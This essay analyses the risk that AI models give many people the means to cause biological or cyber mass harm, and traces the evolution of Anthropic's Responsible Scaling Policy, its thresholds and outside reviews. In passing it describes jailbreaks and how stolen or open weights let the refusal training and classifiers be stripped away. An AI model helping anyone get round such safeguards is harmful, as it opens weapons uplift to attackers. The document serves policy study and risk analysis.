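# Dangerous capabilities that AI could give to many people, and the frameworks that track them

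## The concern that AI will give many people the means to cause mass harm

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that someone could use to cause harm on a very large scale, such as guiding the making of a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Small numbers of specialists have been able to do these things for decades. The concern is that AI models will let many people without that training do them too. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have responded by publishing safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. European and American lawmakers have since written related ideas into law.

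The reasoning behind the frameworks runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing very large numbers of people, or crippling essential computer systems, has so far taken rare skill as well as the wish to do it.
2. Few people have the skill, and hardly any of those few have the wish.
3. A capable enough AI model could supply the skill to anybody who can use it.
4. So the number of people with both could grow, and could grow faster than the defences against them.

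Almost nobody disputes that few people have both the skill and the desire to cause mass harm. People disagree about whether a lack of skill is what has held attackers back, and whether a program that mostly produces text can provide that skill.

### Two statements of the argument

The most general version of this concern applies to any technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In his main example, Bostrom imagines that an atomic bomb could be made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large programmes can produce. He considers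 containing the discovery through secrecy, a ban on nuclear physics or the confiscation of glass, and finds that each attempt would fail or do terrible harm.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from acting, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be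 confident that it is false.

Bostrom's "Type-1 vulnerability" is the case that matters for misuse of AI. It is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to pose this danger. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities probably survive. But if they could spend that year making a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough to cause devastation.

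The chance that someone attempts an attack depends heavily on how many people are able to carry one out, as an example with invented figures shows. Let *N* be the number of able people and *p* the chance that each of them tries in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand able people and about 63 per cent with a million. With ten million, the expected number of attempts is ten a year.

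Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm may be negatively correlated. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, is disciplined, and has a promising career to lose. Exceptions such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, are rare. An AI model that could guide anyone through the work would break the correlation, because the "disturbed loner" would gain the virologist's ability without the virologist's reasons for restraint. In the notation above, both *N* and the average *p* would rise.

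Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to conflict with his view that ability and malice are negatively correlated. He answers that if an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, whatever the relation between ability and malice in the general population. This is statistically sound, but it also means that the record of successful attackers cannot confirm the correlation, which remains a plausible guess about people who have never been in a position to act.

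### The basic concepts

Safety frameworks share a vocabulary, which an example about pastry can explain. In this example, a guild of pastry cooks wants to stop amateurs from making good croissants, and an AI developer has agreed to help.

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might do the unwanted thing, by what steps, and which step the AI would make easier. In this example, the actor is a home cook with an ordinary oven. The steps are finding a recipe, making dough, folding butter into it in thin layers, letting it rise and baking it. Recipes are easy to find, so an AI model that recites one changes little. Most home cooks fail at the folding and don't know why. A model that can diagnose a ruined batch from a description and suggest what to change next time helps with the step where most of them fail.

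In the frameworks, a novice is a person with a basic technical education but no specialist training in the task. The home cook is a novice in this sense, and a trained pastry cook is an expert. The same model may help the novice reach a standard that professionals already meet and help the expert do something no professional has done. These two kinds of help can therefore require different thresholds.

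Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with a stated baseline. Suppose 10 of 100 home cooks succeed at a dish with internet search alone, and 25 of 100 succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of two and a half. The figure depends on the baseline, and would be much larger if the cooks in the comparison had no recipe and smaller if they already had last year's model. The comparison with last year's model comes close to measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including other developers' models. Measured uplift also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Testers who ask a model only a single vague question will underrate it.

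After measuring the ability, the developer can use two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards are meant to stop users from getting the unwanted help. The developer can train the model to refuse, add a classifier (a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks forbidden ones), and watch for suspicious accounts. It may also reserve the full version for verified cooking schools. Some users will look for a jailbreak, an input that gets around the safeguards. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifier and retrain it not to refuse. If the developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone can do the same without stealing them.

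An if-then commitment ties the measurement to the safeguards. For example, a developer might promise that if home cooks with the model succeed at twice the rate of home cooks with search alone, it will not release the model until a tested classifier blocks questions about folding. The "if" is a capability threshold, and the developer fixes both halves before it knows whether keeping the promise will be expensive. Amodei recounts a real case from 2025, when measurements suggesting substantial biological uplift led Anthropic to release its model Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections. He also concedes that the method has a weakness, because Anthropic has found "over and over again" that lines which seemed important beforehand looked silly afterwards.

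### Why biology and computer intrusion come first

The frameworks concentrate on a few of the many technologies that can kill. Amodei puts biology first because an attack could kill so many people and is so hard to defend against. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while people must quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. Computer intrusion is included because AI-led attacks have already happened, some of them large and carried out for state espionage. Amodei thinks these attacks are much less likely to kill than biological ones, and he sees at least some hope that defenders can keep up if they invest.

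The two fields differ just as much in what an AI model can contribute. In biological work, someone must obtain materials, handle them and wait, and a failed experiment may not show what went wrong. The model can advise at each step, but the user must do the physical work, and Amodei estimates that the whole process would take weeks or months. Intrusion consists almost entirely of reading and writing code, so a model with the right tools can do the work itself, and the user could need almost no skill. The model can also find out within seconds whether an attempt failed and repeat it against thousands of targets.

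This also affects testing. An evaluator can run a model on a practice network and count the systems it breaks into, but the effect of its advice on laboratory work can be fully measured only when people try the work in a laboratory. Withholding the ability also does more harm in computing than in biology, because engineers need the same skill to find and repair flaws that attackers use to find and exploit them. Biological knowledge also has good uses, such as vaccine research, but a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software patch.

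Some analysts think this order of priorities leaves out the attacks that terrorists actually carry out. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about the same importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, which Homeland Security News Wire carried in December 2026, supports this view with a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They described using leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn how to arm drones, and a former commander said that AI "gives you accuracy".

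The researcher accepts that none of these cases has reached the scale of a mass-casualty catastrophe, which is why the frameworks leave them to ordinary usage rules. But the interviews also cast doubt on the idea that the danger comes from disturbed loners. Boko Haram already had weapons, recruits and people willing to experiment, and AI made it more effective.

### Objections and replies

When researchers began to warn about language models and biology in 2023, sceptics answered that the information was already on the internet. Amodei replies that this was never quite true, because genomes are freely available but some key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the non-profit SecureBio, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a synthesised answer to a typed question is different from searching for the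 pieces and probably failing to find them. That seems right, since it is hard to learn a technique from scattered papers.

It does not show how large the difference is. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This is a developer's tentative estimate, and a doubled chance of success may still be tiny. Researchers have since run a direct test, a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without a model.

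A more serious objection grants that AI can supply information and denies that information was the obstacle. On this view attackers fail for lack of hands-on skill, materials and a competent organisation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard test case. Its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. They also wanted far worse weapons. Bostrom, citing a 2011 historical study by Richard Danzig and colleagues among other works, notes that the cult sought nuclear and biological arms and would probably have used them. By Amodei's account Seiichi Endo, who had training in virology from Kyoto University, tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola and lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader; its leader was Shoko Asahara.)

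A group with the motive, an organisation and a trained virologist, Endo, still failed at biology. A sceptic can say that Endo already knew most of what a chatbot could have told him, and that it did not help. Amodei draws the opposite lesson. He fears a model that supplies facts less than one that provides something like technical support, which Endo lacked, by repeatedly helping a person of average ability find out why a procedure went wrong over a period of weeks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a similar warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that help with failed experiments could let non-state groups acquire biological agents faster. The paper also stresses that estimates for biological terrorism are particularly uncertain.

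Which of these readings is right depends on how much of a bench scientist's practical skill a model can teach in words, and one failed programme from the 1990s is not enough evidence to settle that. Endo lacked both expertise and resources, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the failure.

Materials have become easier to get. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The United States has no federal rule requiring such companies to screen their orders. The difficulty of obtaining materials is therefore less reassuring. Screening is a defence that has nothing to do with AI, and Amodei supports making it mandatory alongside safeguards on models.

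Earlier fears of this kind also went largely unrealized. *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001 managed only crude chemical and biological weapons of low lethality, despite the Bush administration's fears. The article nonetheless predicts that AI and synthetic biology will change this, partly on the grounds that the warnings now come from industry leaders rather than politicians. This is weak support because those leaders, though they know their models better than anyone, also sell them. Evidence about what the models can do is a better reason to expect a change.

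Even a person with the skill and materials for an attack has to want to carry it out. Amodei calls the gap between a useful model and an actual attacker the best objection he knows, and one he has rarely seen raised. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim, demands months of patience and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The habits of terrorist groups also support this objection. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), written for the think tank CSIS, expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". According to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), their study found that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles made up more than 80 per cent of the past decade's attacks. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026), an article from the Combating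 Terrorism Center at West Point, likewise finds that terrorists favour cheap and reliable tools and that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical.

Amodei replies that motives shift, that ideological terrorists have shown great patience (he cites the hijackers of 2001), and that a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". Still, he would bet against attacks starting the moment they become possible. There is some evidence of attempts at risky work. David Stiefel's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) discusses a report in which Anthropic described several cases of researchers trying to use its models for biological work that could serve good or harmful ends. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity each time, and Stiefel considers the risks manageable as long as safeguards keep pace. The cases show people testing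 the models' limits but not trying to build a weapon, and a company can only report the attempts it detects.

The last objection concerns technology more broadly. In a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing defenders of technological progress argue that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the useful remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but their experience with predictions of environmental disaster taught them to examine how a catastrophe would actually happen and the assumptions behind any number attached to it. They object most to talk of human extinction and of machines with wills of their own, but they regard misuse of AI by governments, criminals and other groups as a real and neglected danger.

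That makes the essay a criticism of how people argue about AI more than of the frameworks, which mostly deal with identifiable paths to harm. It does conflict with Bostrom's view in confidently claiming that societies absorb technologies in familiar ways. He would answer that a long run of white and grey balls cannot show that the urn holds no black one. That is true, but the same reasoning applies to any technology with any record of safety, so it gives no reason to think that AI in particular is the black ball. The evidence for that has to come from measurements of models. The United States has yet to require even a remedy as familiar as DNA screening.

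Both camps can draw on the Manhattan Project. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, another article that Homeland Security News Wire carried, cites the physicists of 1942 as a model. They feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculation and found that it could not. The article argues for assessing AI the same way, judging demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. Careful calculation is better than alarm, but it can still omit an important factor. Bostrom tells the same story and adds a later one. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

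### How a first attack might happen

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, assumes that a major attack has occurred and traces it back to mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. It closes with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack with cyber, biological or chemical means. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group took these figures from definitions in some laws on advanced AI.

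Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. A developer that controls all access to its model can combine training, filters and user monitoring. He thinks it is not especially hard, with all three in place, to make a model "very secure" against consistent misuse, though never perfectly secure. If he is right, an attacker has little reason to target the best-defended model when a less guarded one is good enough. A careful company's safeguards would then protect people only until comparable abilities appear elsewhere, which now takes months or years for open-weight models.

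In 2019, Bostrom proposed that a small number of closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. A closed AI model is already a service of that kind, whereas publishing a model's weights is closer to selling the machine.

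## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The first version relied on numbered safety levels, tests at fixed intervals and a promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. In the latest version, Anthropic relies on written arguments about risk and commits to delay only in situations that depend on what its competitors do.

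### Levels, intervals and a buffer

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the numbered biosafety levels used in biology laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. ASL-2 set out safeguards for the models of the time, and ASL-3 set out stricter ones for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away, according to its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

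The levels worked as if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This implies that Anthropic would have to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic therefore needed warning before a model became dangerous. Version 1.0 required a full round of tests every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. The tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Suppose a model finishes one round just below the warning threshold. If its successor has four times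 the effective compute by the next round, it will still be a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, below the dangerous level.

The calculation only helps if testers can tell how far a model is from the dangerous level. In a review of the policy's first year, included in its log of policy updates (2026), Anthropic admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

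Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. The poor elicitation seems more serious than the late finish because it could have hidden a dangerous ability.

### Arguments in place of tests

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Until then, "ASL-3" could mean either a class of models or the safeguards those models needed. Anthropic kept the term for the safeguards and used "Capability Thresholds" for the abilities that required them. If a model crossed the threshold for weapons but not the one for AI research, Anthropic could now strengthen only the protections that the weapons threshold required.

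Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or trigger a warning well below the level that matters. The company's most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each set beforehand. In the pastry example, a guild that in January chose ten written questions about folding would learn little from them in June about a model that can diagnose a ruined batch from a photograph.

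The drawback is that an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. A score either crosses a threshold or doesn't, but the company that wants to release the model has to judge what counts as "far enough". Anthropic tried to offset this with Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which gathered the evidence for decision-makers, and with provisions for internal critique and outside expert advice.

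Anthropic loosened other rules for similar reasons. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and a figure of 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, and instead asked testers to match the effort of a real adversary. The policy still included the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

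In version 2.1 (31 March 2025), Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons, and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.

Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons at this level comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any request would more easily give them that access than a theft by one of the few employees able to commit it. This reasoning is plausible if the worry is novices. But Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it relaxed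 the standard at about the time it had to meet it.

### Version 3.0 and the collective-action argument

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, the company said the earlier versions had had some success: the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to build better classifiers, other developers had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks.

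Anthropic had also expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could still take precautions with its own models, and did, but it had little evidence to persuade others to act.

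Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that the policy's higher levels would need also looked impossible for a single company. The top level on the research organisation RAND's security scale for model weights, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND describes it as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It gave up the unconditional pledge instead, arguing that the risk to society depends on all developers' models together. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on with weak ones, the dangerous models would arrive anyway. The developer that stopped would fall behind and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models,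 and the least careful companies would set the pace. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is sound if a pause by one company has little influence on the others. There is some reason to doubt that, since Anthropic credits its first policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. If competitors copied the strict version, they may copy the looser one too. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals could also make the same argument, and most developers probably believe that about themselves.

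The new policy lists in separate columns the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says of the latter that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals on which Anthropic grades itself, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models every three to six months.

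In February 2026, Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal in October, three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic both set it and decided that it had been met.

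### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which covers what is left of the pledge. In version 3.4 it describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
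- **All relevant competitors have strong safeguards.** Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them.
- **One competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply if two developers were level with it and one of them had weak safeguards, because Anthropic would not be in the lead and its competitors would not all be careful. This seems to be the most likely situation in a competitive industry, and it is the one the collective-action argument is about. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described the change as a refusal to stop work on a dangerous model once a competitor has released one as good. Under the appendix, a competitor only needs to be close to having such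 a model.

"Highly capable" also has a special meaning in this appendix, where Anthropic uses it for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses only the weapons thresholds does not trigger any commitment to delay in the appendix, whatever competitors are doing. For weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections. In version 3.1 (2 April 2026), it made explicit that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so.

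### Broken promise or honest correction

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another's commitments. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance, given that it was not going to keep the promises.

An Anthropic employee answers part of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The employee concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was, in the post's words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

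Both accounts of the text are right, and the dispute is about whether people were entitled to rely on a promise with an escape clause. Mowshowitz has the stronger case, and I think most readers of the 2025 version would agree, because its opening lines refer to a public commitment, and a commitment is useful only if others can plan around it.

 That does not show that keeping the promise would have been wiser.

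In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic has to offer a "strong argument", but it judges the argument itself and can change the policy at any time, so the policy depends entirely on trust. He also points out that if the industry column describes what safety requires, Anthropic falls short by its own account whenever it does less. The criticism continued into October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among Anthropic's failings, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including aggressive filtering of biological requests.

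In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the research organisation GovAI give the new policy a mixed review. They welcome the added transparency of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. They worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, and they think its net effect depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how those developers respond.

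### The wording of the weapons thresholds

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for weapons. Both cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the 2025 versions also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.4 has no threshold for computer intrusion. The table breaks each definition into its parts.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
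| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
| To do what | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design an agent and take the work all the way to deployment |
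| Against which baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| How severe the harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The non-novel threshold concerns novices who lack practical skill. It covers both making and deploying the weapon, so a model that explains one step but leaves the user stuck at the next may not reach it. The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly". Amodei estimated that models in 2025 perhaps doubled or tripled the chance of success in some areas. That increase might or might not qualify, and the answer could depend on whether the original chance was one in ten or one in a million. The severity is also vague, since Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

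The novel threshold concerns teams that already have money and training but lack one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example). A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of those specialists. Significant help is not enough, so a model that made the team twice as fast would not cross the threshold if the team still needed the specialist.

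A fixed 2023 baseline captures small gains that add up across models. If each model were compared only with the one before, ten releases could each add too little to count, even though the tenth did the specialist's whole job. But testers can't recruit a team from 2023, so they have to estimate what one would have managed. Estimating this will get harder as scientists grow used to working with AI.

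The definition also reflects Anthropic's view that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to new weapons of this kind. Sceptics who think that materials, hands-on skill or organisation hold attackers back would expect the danger to change little when a model crosses this threshold.

Some groups fit neither definition neatly. Aum Shinrikyo had money and a trained virologist, which is more than a basic technical background, but it tried to produce known agents. A model that significantly helps novices would presumably help such a group too, but a model could help people with some training well before it was of much use to novices, and neither threshold would mark that point.

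Anthropic's plans for its own safeguards differ most from its recommendations to the industry when it comes to novel weapons. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, payments for jailbreak reports and security controls, and it expects to meet its recommendation to the industry. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and to share advice on early detection with policymakers. It recommends that the industry go further and make even well-funded attackers unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to RAND's SL4, one step below the level that RAND considers out of reach, but it does not list SL4 among its own plans for this threshold.

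### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The policy also has a threshold for automated research, which is relevant to misuse because fast AI progress could bring the weapons abilities before anyone has prepared for them. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A doubling of the rate of AI progress would also cross it, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

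Anthropic explains "double" with an example. If developers train with three times as much compute in an ordinary year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined scale-up is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the result is an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic has had to revise the definition repeatedly. Readers of version 3.0 could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is a weaker condition than a doubling of progress because research also depends on compute and other inputs. Anthropic ruled out this reading in version 3.1.

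Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have halved without the tools, perhaps for lack of chips, and the tools brought it back to its usual pace. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened, but the overall rate hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, since it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement, and it concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". The evidence also comes late, because faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it is finished.

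### Risk Reports and METR's reviews

A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released by a given date, and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, Anthropic must set out the evidence on what the models can do, describe the safeguards and judge the remaining risk. It must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so, even if competitors' models make the marginal risk small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must all agree.

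The reports have revealed failures. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the second report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past rating for non-novel weapons for the worse.

Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2 (29 April 2026), the Trust can also demand a review of any report, though Anthropic may keep the result private. Anthropic has also voluntarily given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to unpublished material. The February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded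 that the report did not adequately support this claim, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

The August report led to a sharper disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, while METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

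METR's review also had limits. Anthropic could remove non-public information from it, although METR was free to disclose that this had happened.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. As Zinner reports, it based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and a day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. But it is unclear which duties have begun, because the automatic requirement for outside review applies to models that have crossed the threshold, while the commitment to delay when in the lead also applies to models that are about to exist.

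Two days after the filing, Zinner found nothing on Anthropic's policy page newer than the August report, which suggests that version 3.4 was still in force. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei called the six-week training delay a proactive step and said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted it. The company had gone public only eleven days earlier,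 so the decision is some evidence that it will accept costs without a binding rule. But the delay was short, and Anthropic chose its start and end dates.

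## Calculating a threshold from expected deaths in biological attacks

Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly help" in its threshold for non-novel weapons, so a reader can't tell how much danger a model just below the threshold might pose, or why the threshold belongs there. Another way to set a threshold is to decide how many deaths, at what likelihood, would be too many, and then work out what ability would cause them.

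### Limits on risk and limits on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe the harm may be. A risk threshold might be that no model may raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points.

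Regulators of older industries routinely use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in about 114,000 aircraft-years. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. AI developers still mostly use capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

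The danger from an ability depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can access the model, and how well society is defended. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be stricter than the danger warrants, or can unintentionally allow more risk in one field than in another.

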